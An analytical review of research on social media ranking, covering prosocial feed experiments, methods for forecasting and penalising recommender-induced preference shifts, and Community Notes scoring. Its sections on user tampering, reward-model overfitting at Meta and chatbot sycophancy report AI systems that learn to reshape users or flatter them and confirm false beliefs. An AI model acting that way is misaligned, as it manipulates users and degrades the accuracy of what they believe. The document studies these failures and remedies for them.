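The pooled average may also hide a difference between groups. Among participants who were not Democrats, the five rankers together lowered news knowledge by 0.147 SD, while Democrats showed a small, non-significant gain. The researchers tested many combinations of outcomes and groups, so this could be due to chance. If the decline among non-Democrats is real, a platform that monitored only the overall average would miss it, because that average barely moved.

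Add News had the largest estimated reduction in hostility and the lowest estimate for knowledge. A platform could truthfully claim that such a feed reduces polarization, but it would have no grounds for claiming that the feed protects users from false beliefs, since people can feel warmer towards the other party while remaining just as wrong about what it has done.

### The Pareto frontier, and why X may be inside it

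Platforms often argue that socially better feeds reduce engagement. Economists would describe this as a claim about the Pareto frontier, the set of designs for which no available alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. A platform on the frontier for engagement and social benefit can increase one only by reducing the other, while a platform inside it could switch to a design that increases one without reducing the other.

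Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like such a design for X. People assigned to it became less polarized and spent 0.48 minutes a day longer on X, an increase of about 16% over the average of about three minutes. They also liked, shared and otherwise reacted to more posts there. In its announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says it does not know why people spent more time on X but less on Facebook and Reddit.

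Facebook's losses do not prove that it is on the frontier, because proving that would require ruling out every untried design. One better design is enough to show that a platform is inside the frontier.

The evidence about X has several weaknesses. Each ranker changed all three platforms at once, so the fall in polarization may have come partly from Facebook or Reddit. Among participants who had not used X before the rankers started, the pooled fall was smaller (0.015 SD) and not significant. This is consistent with X having the largest effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. The experiment also measured minutes on desktop computers, which are not the same as profit. And the ranker only worked on posts that X had already selected, so the result suggests that X could order those posts better, but not that it could stop predicting engagement.

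The result also depends on which aims are compared. The new ranking is better than X's own feed on polarization and time on X, but not detectably better on news knowledge. A platform might therefore move closer to the frontier for civility and engagement without improving what its users know.

Stray and colleagues present the pooled figure of 0.32 minutes on X as an average across all five rankers, but it is identical to their figure for the two Perspective rankers alone. The pooled figures for Facebook and Reddit match in the same way. A likely reason is that the model compares people only with others who have the same start date. It gives the control group a start date in September, like that of the Perspective rankers, so the three rankers that started in October have almost nobody to be compared with. The separate estimates avoid this by resetting the control group's start date for each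 ranker. A plain average of those five estimates is +0.13 minutes on X, −0.29 on Facebook and −0.12 on Reddit. The direction is the same, but the gain on X is less than half as large, mainly because Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The pooled polarization figure does not have this problem.

### Dropouts, phones and averages

Recruiting enough people was hard. More than 250,000 started a screening questionnaire, 17,095 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for a week. The researchers spent over $400,000, most of it on finding participants. They suspect that many people uninstalled the extension because they were confused about when they would be paid.

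Losing participants early makes the sample unusual, but it should not bias the comparison between feeds. The researchers left everyone's feed in its normal order for at least 14 days, so nobody who removed the extension in the first week did so because of a ranker.

Later losses are more worrying. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, when the original plan had allowed for up to 12,000. Just over half of the 9,386 answered at least one of the two follow-up surveys. The treated and control groups did so at almost the same rate, but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each. If Add News drove away the people it annoyed most, those who remained would look more tolerant than the full group. The researchers checked for such differences in demographics, social media use and initial polarization, and found no sign of them. They also compared each person's later answers with their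 earlier ones, so dropout would distort the result only if the people who left would have changed their opinions differently from those who stayed.

The extension did not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. The researchers chose people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but some may still have seen most of their posts in an ordinary feed. This probably makes the measured effect on polarization too small. It also makes the results for time spent on the platforms harder to interpret, because someone bored by the altered Facebook feed on a laptop could switch to the ordinary one on a phone.

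The researchers preregistered their plan to pool the rankers, which helps to detect small effects. The estimates for all five rankers were in the direction of less polarization, but the average describes a mixture that nobody used, and it is not possible to tell from the data which ranker worked best. The researchers had also named ten primary outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The pooled result for polarization (p ≈ 0.02) would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests, though the worsening of users' reported experience would be. The fall in polarization is more believable because an earlier experiment had found something similar.

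### A week with fewer hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment on X in the summer of 2024 and published it in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They targeted hostile posts rather than rewarding constructive ones. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased treatment of politically charged facts. A post with four or more of these features counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts participants normally saw met this definition.

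The 1,256 participants used their ordinary feed for three days and then entered one of two parallel experiments for a week. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. In the other, it added hostile posts to them, taken from other participants' feeds. A preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details:

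| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger reported while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if the feed had no effect. Participants probably were not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because about three-quarters noticed no difference in their experience. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted, because that survey took place the day after the experiment ended.

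Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the earlier study's 2.1 degrees, but the figures measure different things. The 2.1 is the change in warmth towards the other party alone. The 1.5 is the change in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, and seems to come partly from people cooling towards their own. The two studies' effects on warmth towards the other party therefore probably differ by more than these figures suggest. A likely cause is that participants in the earlier study received more treatment. They had been told to use X daily on a computer and spent an average of 44 minutes a day there.

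The two studies also differ on engagement with X. The preprint reported no significant change in time spent or likes, but press accounts of the published article describe a small drop in engagement. The Decoder reports that people with the less hostile feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, and ScienceBlog adds that they reacted slightly more often to the posts they saw. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the most similar of the five later rankers, and it increased time on X. Perhaps promoting constructive posts makes up for the loss of hostile ones. Or perhaps a week is too short to show the full effect, as it would have been for YouTube's demotion of trashy videos. Until someone explains the difference, it remains uncertain whether X could reduce hostility without losing engagement. The findings also come from X in 2024, and the platform has since replaced its ranking model.

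### Correcting beliefs about other people

Neither experiment improved users' knowledge of the news, but users also form beliefs about each other. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) tested these beliefs on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed for its users, in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. The paper is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results, which makes it harder to highlight only favorable findings.

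The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a new "diversified extremity" feed for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The new feed reduced the influence of people who post a lot. In *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady told Kellogg Insight that the design involves no top-down decision about content. If so, that would largely answer the objection from autonomy. But according to Northwestern University, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, which does require a judgment about content.

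After the election, the engagement feed showed people 57% more political posts and nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological one. Toxic content rose by only 13–17%, according to an online digest of the paper. The new feed showed 6–7% less moral, emotional and group-related content combined than the engagement feed.

Each week, participants estimated what other users thought about political dialogue, and the researchers compared these estimates with what those users actually thought. The engagement feed made participants' estimates of what others find appropriate less accurate by about five scale points. Its users overestimated how much others disapproved of toxic posts. (Northwestern's press release quotes Brady as saying the reverse, but Kellogg Insight and the digest both say users overestimated disapproval.) Brady suggests that toxic posts often appear alongside angry replies,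 which make a network look less tolerant than it is.

The new feed's ranking made these judgments more accurate. But it did not significantly correct users' impression of how much the two parties dislike each other, which the engagement feed had raised by about 4.5 points after the election.

After the election, users of the engagement feed enjoyed Bluesky less than users of the new feed did, even though people rated the new feed's posts as slightly less enjoyable. A survey about single posts might therefore have favoured the engagement feed, which people enjoyed less overall.

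Participants' own hostility did not change significantly, but the study could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.2 SD, seven times the pooled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The results also may not carry over to X or Facebook, because Bluesky's users lean left.

### When everyone gets the new feed

All three experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users while the rest of the network stayed the same. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopts one of their rankings for everyone, because less polarized users would share posts that are less polarizing, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively.

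The first of these effects is plausible, but the second could go in either direction, since writers adapt to what a ranking rewards, as they did on Facebook after 2018. Perspective gives high scores to text that sounds compassionate, reasonable and personal. A campaign could learn to open every attack with a touching story, and a sincere parent's false account of a vaccine injury might score very well. In a lecture also called *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026), one of the project's researchers, discussed its reliance on toxicity scores as one of the difficulties. Writers who know that a platform ranks by such scores would have good reason to exploit scoring errors.

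The experiment also can't show whether the effects lasted, because the researchers did not survey people again after removing the extension in February 2025. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge announcement calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the data support only a small difference while the altered feed was running. Nobody has tested whether a gentler feed has lasting effects, as X's algorithm seems to have had in 2023.

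Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would let people on Bluesky and related apps use feeds like these or create their own. If whole communities adopt them, researchers could start to see how writers respond. But people who choose such a feed will differ from those who don't, so researchers would still need to assign it at random to measure its effects, preferably to entire groups of people who follow one another.

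## Predicting and penalising changes in users before a recommender is released

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to alter thousands of people's feeds to learn how each ranker affected them. Testing every design this way exposes users to the bad ones. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for predicting a recommender's effects from records of past behaviour before release, then training the recommender to avoid effects that look suspicious. The paper focused on preference shifts, which are changes that the recommender causes in what a user wants, and tested the method on simulated users.

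### Why a long horizon rewards changing the user

X's formula scores each post by the reactions it will probably draw now. Some companies also train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a long series of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that YouTube's live tests of this method changed watch time by less than 1%. If the reward is engagement over months, the system is rewarded for anything that makes its users click more later, including a change in the users themselves.

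Take a user who clicks on posts about topic A with probability 0.5, however many of them the feed shows. Topic B also starts at 0.5, but every showing raises the probability by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. Over five rounds of one post each, the expected clicks are:

only A: 5 × 0.5 = 2.5

only B: 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 3.5

Training a recommender to maximise total clicks favours B, and the user ends up liking B much more than before, though nobody asked for this change. The change increases clicks because a user who loves B is easier to satisfy.

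A short-sighted system scores both topics equally in the first round. The contrast is clearer if B starts at 0.4, because a short-sighted system then shows A every time. Showing only B gets 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 3.0 clicks, compared with 2.5 for showing only A, so a long-horizon system shows B even though the first post is less likely to be clicked. But if each click is worth less than about 57% of a click one round earlier, showing only A scores higher.

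A designer can subtract a penalty for the shift:

score = expected clicks − λ × shift

In the first version of the example, B moves the user by 0.4 and scores 3.5 − 0.4λ, while A scores 2.5. The gain from changing the user disappears once the weight λ exceeds 2.5. This threshold rises with the length of the run. Over ten rounds B gets 8.0 clicks and A gets 5.0, so λ has to exceed 7.5, although the shift is still 0.4. A weight that is large enough in a short test may therefore be too small once people use the system for months.

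Evans and Kasirzadeh named this kind of behaviour in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). In their simulation, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises, a simple reinforcement learner polarised users with its early recommendations and then got steadier clicks by catering to them. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, explains that this relied on simulated users becoming more polarised when they saw opposing views, an effect that a 2018 study had found on real social media. The simulation therefore shows that a system can learn to exploit this weakness if users have it, but it doesn't measure how common the weakness is among real users.

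Short-sighted training, which optimises one recommendation at a time, only partly protects users from being changed by a recommender. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), distinguish an incentive that exists from one that the training process can pick up. For example, if some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, a system scores better when the less predictable users leave. Short-sighted training hides this benefit, but an outer loop that runs several systems, copies the most successful and discards the rest can reveal it again. A company also runs an outer loop if it trains short-sighted models but launches whichever had the best monthly figures.

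### Forecasting a shift from past behaviour

The method that Carroll and colleagues propose works like this:

1. Choose a rule that links wants to choices. The method describes a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, u and x, and takes the item's value to the user to be their product, u·x. Nobody can observe u, so the researchers assume that the chance of picking an item is proportional to e^(β × u·x), adjusted for how common such items are in the list on screen. The number β says how predictably people pick what they value.
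2. Train a user model on logs of what people saw and picked. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's preferences at the next moment. The rule turns the estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.
3. Simulate the unreleased recommender. Starting from a real user's history, the new recommender produces a list, the user model simulates a pick, both go into the history, and the cycle repeats. The average of many such runs is a forecast of what users would come to want.
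4. Compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes that the designers have no particular reason to distrust.
5. Add this comparison to the reward, and train the recommender on the simulated users.

The model's forecasts are unreliable for recommenders very different from those in the logs, so the logs should come from many kinds of recommender. The logs also record people whom an older recommender has already influenced. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a method that uses later behaviour to estimate what each user wanted at the start, then simulates how that user would have changed under a different recommender.

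The fourth step spares the designers from saying which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the user saw random posts. The ideal comparison would be someone who could look through all the content there is and choose freely, and random posts are a practical stand-in. The distance from a safe shift is:

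distance = Σ (value of the picked items under actual preferences − value of the same items under safe preferences)

This does not measure how far preferences have moved. It measures whether the person the user would otherwise have been would have valued the same items. After some rearranging, the penalised objective becomes:

score = V(actual) + ν₁ × V(initial) + ν₂ × V(random)

V(actual) is ordinary engagement. V(initial) and V(random) value the same picks by the two sets of safe preferences, and the designer chooses the weights ν₁ and ν₂. Here are the three values in the example where B starts at 0.4:

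| Preferences used to value the posts | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, as the feed changes them | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Initial | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| After random posts | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the last row, a random feed shows B half the time, so the chance of a click on B rises by an average of 0.05 a round. With both weights at 1, the two feeds tie at 7.5. More weight on initial preferences favours A. More weight on the random baseline makes no difference, because random posts would also have drawn the user towards B. If B starts level with A at 0.5, no choice of weights favours A, so the method treats a move between two things the user liked equally as harmless. A plain penalty on the shift would favour A.

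### What the simulation showed

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because they could look up those users' true preferences. The simulation represented preferences as directions on a circle, and users began at around 130°. It followed an economic theory in which people choose their preferences, so users drifted towards wanting what they expected to see. Their choices were also more predictable when their preferences lay in certain parts of the circle, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift their preferences towards those parts.

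The table gives average totals per user for systems that could train directly on the simulated users, with equal weights on all three values.

| | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by preferences after random posts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
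| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system got the most engagement, but with items that its users would originally have valued at about zero. The penalty raised that value to 6.21. It also cut engagement by 30%, to less than the ordinary short-sighted system got, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. Facebook, which turned down a fix if it materially reduced MSI, would probably not have accepted that loss. The high sum is also less impressive because the researchers trained the system to maximise it.

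A real platform would have only the learned user model, not users' true preferences. Long-horizon systems trained on simulated users from this model had true sums of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model's own estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which put the two systems in the right order but more than doubled the score of the unpenalised system. The model also got the sign wrong for that system's value by the random-post baseline, estimating +1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. The right order is enough for choosing between designs, but telling users how much a feed is likely to change them requires estimates of the right size.

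Even with a somewhat wrong choice rule in the first step, the model predicted preferences nearly as well as a calculation that was given the rules governing the simulated users. A bad rule also makes visible clicks harder to predict, so a platform could notice the problem. The bigger doubt is whether real people resemble the simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. They also acknowledge that real preferences depend partly on beliefs about the world, and that modelling those beliefs would take far more data.

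### Tests since 2022

Two master's theses extended the simulation work. In one, Sparr trained recommenders with rewards for polarising or depolarising users, to show that an owner could do either on purpose. A model that predicts how users will change can help an owner cause such changes as well as prevent them, so a platform that builds one also has to restrict who may use it.

Mondragón Briseño (2024), in *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, simulated the readers of a book recommender. Their preferences changed by 2.58% when the system promoted nothing in particular, by 9.79% when it secretly promoted certain books, and by 4.01% when readers knew its intentions. Awareness therefore removed about four-fifths of the change that secret promotion added. However, the programmer specified how the simulated readers would react to awareness, so the result doesn't show that notices would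 work as well on real readers.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment in which real people used a music recommender. Participants who had a reason to shape their later recommendations gave more likes and dislikes and spent less time on each song. They were clicking partly to steer the recommender. A user model that treats each like as a sign of what someone wants at that moment will be wrong about such people, and may show a shift in preferences when only their tactics have changed.

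None of these three studies tried a penalised recommender on real users. A platform could start by testing the forecasts: releasing a new ranking to a small random group, surveying the group for several months, and comparing the answers with the user model's predictions.

### Removing the reason to change users

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for the source of a recommender's incentive to change users instead of penalising the changes. They draw the recommender as a causal diagram, with arrows from the chosen posts to the user's opinions and from those opinions to clicks, which are the reward. They prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward, as one does here through the user's opinions.

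Their remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts for the user as they originally were. Changing the user then doesn't increase the reward, because the prediction stays the same. In the example where B starts at 0.4, the model predicts 0.4 for B however often the feed shows it, so A has the higher total reward, 2.5 compared with 2.0.

This works only if the model describes the original user. If the designers fit it to logs of people who had each seen five posts about B and clicked on an average of three, the model predicts 0.6 for B, and the system shows B after all. Everitt and colleagues warn against fitting the model this way and suggest predicting the clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes a similar point about the remedy and adds that fitting such models to past user data is common.

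Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea to anything "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm it by deliberate manipulation. Political beliefs are an example. Their method credits an action only with the effects on the reward that do not pass through the delicate thing.

They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, with someone standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river because the short path earns 10 points and the long way round earns 1. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A recommender of this kind could keep up with interests its users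 picked up elsewhere without gaining from creating them, whereas a model frozen when the user signed up would go out of date.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training time rose by less than 15%. Preferences changed more slowly, but they still changed, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when recommendations were random. Removing the incentive is enough only when side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove.

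The penalty of Carroll and colleagues has the advantage here of counting accidental changes as well as profitable ones, and it is easier to check against reality. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot, in general, isolate the effect along one path over several steps. A platform therefore could not use an ordinary test on users to confirm that it had estimated this effect correctly. It would have to rely on a simulation, which requires a user model like the one whose estimates were wrong for the bad system above.

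### Whether random posts are a neutral baseline

Each remedy compares the user with an alternative version of the same person. Showing random posts is the most questionable way to produce that version. The posts are neutral in the narrow sense that nobody selected them in response to the user, but they still have effects. In the example where B starts at 0.4, random posts raise the chance of a click on B to 0.6 by the fifth round.

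A random feed also depends on the pool of posts it is drawn from. An organised campaign that posts ten times as much as everyone else would fill much of the feed, and the method would then treat the campaign's influence as natural. Random posts also mislead people on subjects where most posts are wrong, so using them as the baseline doesn't ensure accuracy.

Carroll and colleagues present the random feed as an approximation and use it only to flag a recommender for closer inspection. In *Constructive Alignment*, a theoretical paper, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that the right comparison depends on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be what a student would come to want with a human tutor. For a social network, a chronological feed seems more realistic than a random one, though existing users' chronological feeds include accounts that the algorithm led them to follow, as on X. Evaluators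 should probably use several baselines and name them. A recommender that looks bad against all of them deserves suspicion, but if it looks bad only against random posts, the reason may be that its posts are better than random ones.

Without a chosen baseline for good preferences, a recommender could be required to do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the user might have. Later work by Carroll and colleagues, which Kanwal and Tran summarise, shows that inaction always meets this requirement and that often little else does. Someone therefore has to decide which of a user's past, present or possible preferences count. Every training method already favours some of them implicitly, as when an engagement-based recommender favours those the user has at the moment.

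### Changes that users welcome

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that none of these remedies separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences; for example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A cooking feed that gradually gave this person a taste for mushrooms would cause a welcome change, but a penalty on preference shifts would discourage it.

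People usually approve of developing their own tastes through experience and knowledge, but object when someone else changes those tastes without permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest asking users first, much as film classifications warn viewers before the film starts. A system could also show users the tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct any mistakes.

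A platform could use the forecasts of Carroll and colleagues to write such a question. It might tell a user that people with a similar history end up reading twice as much about politics after three months on a feed, and ask whether they want that. This would disclose an effect before it happened, whereas a notice about a past experiment can only disclose it afterwards. If the forecast predicted a change in the wrong direction, asking would be worse than saying nothing. People can answer only a few questions like this, so a platform could not ask one for every post.

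Ashton and Franklin note that a recommender might gain users' consent by changing their meta-preferences so that they approve of its other changes. Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how hard they are to change. When users are asked for approval matters too, because their preferences may already have changed. One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions is that people should endorse what happened to them when they look back on it. In the example, the user ends up clicking on B with probability 0.9. By those final preferences, the five B posts were worth 4.5 clicks and five A posts would have been worth only 2.5, so the user will look back and approve of the feed that changed them. Kanwal and Tran guard against this by also limiting how far and how fast a system may move preferences from a baseline. Asking users beforehand helps too, since the feed has not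 yet had a chance to influence their answer.

### Penalising errors instead of change

Preferences also shift when users learn. Suppose a reader clicks on posts about a miracle cure with probability 0.6, until a good article explains that the cure doesn't work and the probability falls to 0.2. This shift of 0.4 is the same size as the one in the first example, and a plain penalty would make the system less likely to show the article. The penalty can also miss beliefs that become less accurate, because they don't always change what people click. For example, someone who has always clicked on crime reports may come to overestimate the number of burglaries while their clicks stay the same.

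Part of the trouble is that researchers often use "preferences" to cover beliefs too, as Ashton and Franklin observe. Kanwal and Tran model the two separately and add a condition for beliefs. For every factual belief that influences what the user wants,

expected error after the next step ≤ error now

For forecasts, they suggest measuring error with the Brier score, the squared error that Burton and colleagues used, with probabilities written from 0 to 1. If a user gives a 70% chance to an event that later happens, the error is 0.3² = 0.09. One feed moves the user to 90%, which cuts the error to 0.01. Another moves the user to 50%, which raises it to 0.25. Both shifts are 20 percentage points, so a penalty on change would be the same for both, but a penalty on increased error would apply only to the second.

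To use this in the method of Carroll and colleagues, a platform would need questions with known answers on many subjects, and volunteers who state their beliefs before and after using different feeds. Clicks alone can't supply this information. The user model would then have to predict beliefs as well as picks, and the objective could become:

score = engagement − λ × Σ max(0, error with the new feed − error with a comparison feed)

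The sum runs over subjects, so better beliefs about football cannot make up for worse ones about vaccines. The comparison feed is included because users' errors can grow for reasons unrelated to the new feed. For example, people's knowledge of the news goes out of date every week, so almost any feed would fail Kanwal and Tran's condition on that subject.

This penalty makes the user's beliefs part of what the system optimises, which gives the system an incentive to control them, a danger that Farquhar and colleagues tried to remove. The system could lower the measured error by drilling users on the test questions while their other beliefs became less accurate. To detect this, the platform would have to keep some questions out of training and measure users' error on those. Someone also has to choose the questions, which raises the objection from autonomy again, though judging a few hundred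 settled questions gives them less power than judging every post would. Kanwal and Tran apply their condition only to factual error, not to moral disagreement, and urge caution where good evidence is scarce.

The practical limit would be a shortage of data on users' beliefs. A large platform records clicks continuously, whereas belief surveys reach thousands of people at best. Even the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not establish whether adding news made people slightly better informed or noticeably worse informed. A user model trained on so little data would give very uncertain forecasts of changes in belief.

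### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Companies also train chatbots on users' reactions, which favours sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them. Sycophancy is not quite user tampering, because a chatbot can win users' approval without changing them. But the cause is similar. The reward depends on how the user reacts, so a pleasing false answer can be rewarded more than a true one.

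*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight versions, each tuned for engagement, and compared them with earlier ones in seven-day tests on real users. Seven of the eight raised engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% on Meta's measure of engagement depth.

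The team also trained models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up. Users often gave one at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the models gave higher scores to flattery. They also scored long answers above clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues concluded that such signals were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, and used them only to help select good answers for training.

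The reward model, which estimates which answer people would prefer, chose the twelfth version's answers about 70% of the time, yet real engagement fell. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning that a version had learned to score well with the reward model rather than give answers people prefer. Carroll and colleagues' recommender could fail in the same way because it trains on simulated users.

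Meta's tests measured engagement, not what users came to believe. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) measured the accuracy of chatbots themselves. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they trained five language models to give warmer answers. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes matter, such as medical advice. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. The researchers trained for warmth directly rather than on user ratings, so the result shows what happens if ratings reward warmth but doesn't establish whether ratings do reward it.

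*Position* (2026), which argues for chatbots that serve people's long-term well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of training on short-term approval. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its chatbot too flattering. It also describes reports of people whose delusions deepened over long conversations in which a chatbot kept affirming them. Such reports can't show how common the problem is. Finding out would require asking people what they believe before and after weeks of conversation, and comparing them with a group that used a less agreeable version.

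## Community Notes: showing context that opposing sides both rate helpful

Community Notes places short corrections under misleading posts on X, but only if users who usually disagree with each other approve them. This requirement distinguishes it from a chatbot trained on users' approval, which learns to please whoever it is talking to. The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter published the algorithm for selecting notes in *Birdwatch* (2022), and X still uses the core of that algorithm.

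### From a draft to a published note

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, and Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe roughly these steps:

1. A user signs up as a contributor and begins by rating other people's notes. Contributors whose ratings match the eventual results often enough may write notes themselves.
2. A contributor writes a note on a post, usually with a link to a source. At first only other contributors see it.
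3. Other contributors rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
4. Every hour, X refits a statistical model to the whole table of ratings, which covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. The model gives each note a score.
5. If the score reaches 0.40 and the note passes some further checks, X holds it back briefly and then shows it to everyone under the post.
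6. New ratings can still remove the note, or publish one that failed earlier, until its status locks two weeks after the contributor wrote it.

Most notes never get past the starting status, "Needs More Ratings".

### How the model separates approval from viewpoint

The model is a matrix factorisation, a standard technique in recommender systems that summarises a huge table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each item. A shop uses it to predict what one customer will like. Community Notes uses it to find notes that people like whatever their viewpoint:

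predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the global mean and i_u is the rater's intercept, which is high for people who rate most notes helpful. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single axis of viewpoint, which the model learns from the ratings without data on anyone's politics. If the rater and note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and the predicted rating rises. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that the other terms can't explain, and it is the score that has to reach 0.40.

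The model chooses all these numbers to minimise

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (squared factors)

The last two terms are penalties that keep the numbers small when there is little evidence for large ones.

In an invented example, two notes each have 16 helpful and 4 unhelpful ratings. Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and every rater's factor is either +1 or −1.

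| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the + side | 8 of 10 | 16 of 16 |
| Helpful ratings from the − side | 8 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Note intercept without penalties | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Note intercept with penalties | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Note factor with penalties | 0 | 0.51 |

A simple vote would treat the notes alike. Without penalties, the note intercept in this example is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the global mean. Note B's intercept is (1 + 0)/2 − 0.2 = 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if a thousand people on the + side had approved the note. Note B also fails a separate check, which requires a factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

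The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model tends to explain approval by viewpoint. If only raters on the + side had rated note B, and all had approved, its intercept could not exceed about 0.13, no matter how many there were.

The intercept penalty also makes the threshold depend on the number of ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero:

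i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is their average after subtracting the global mean, leniency and viewpoint. With an r̄ of 0.8, a note needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40. With 0.6 it needs 18, and with 0.45 it needs 72. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that failed only this threshold and found that a third of them would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they had. An extra favourable rating can even sink a note. If the model already expected 0.7 from a lenient rater, a "helpful" adds only 0.3, which pulls down a note that stands at exactly 0.40.

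X has since added other models around this core. One of them, in use since November 2025, can publish notes with fewer ratings.

Bridging has worked better for choosing notes than for ordering feeds. In the experiment by Burton and colleagues, bridging raised consensus only relative to personalised ranking, and the bridging feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had very small effects.

### Whether the notes are accurate

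The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a 2024 study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues found 97% of the notes they examined entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Notes about a disputed election count may be less accurate, because vaccine questions often have a well-established answer that a contributor can look up. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, reports that contributors often agree with professional fact-checkers.

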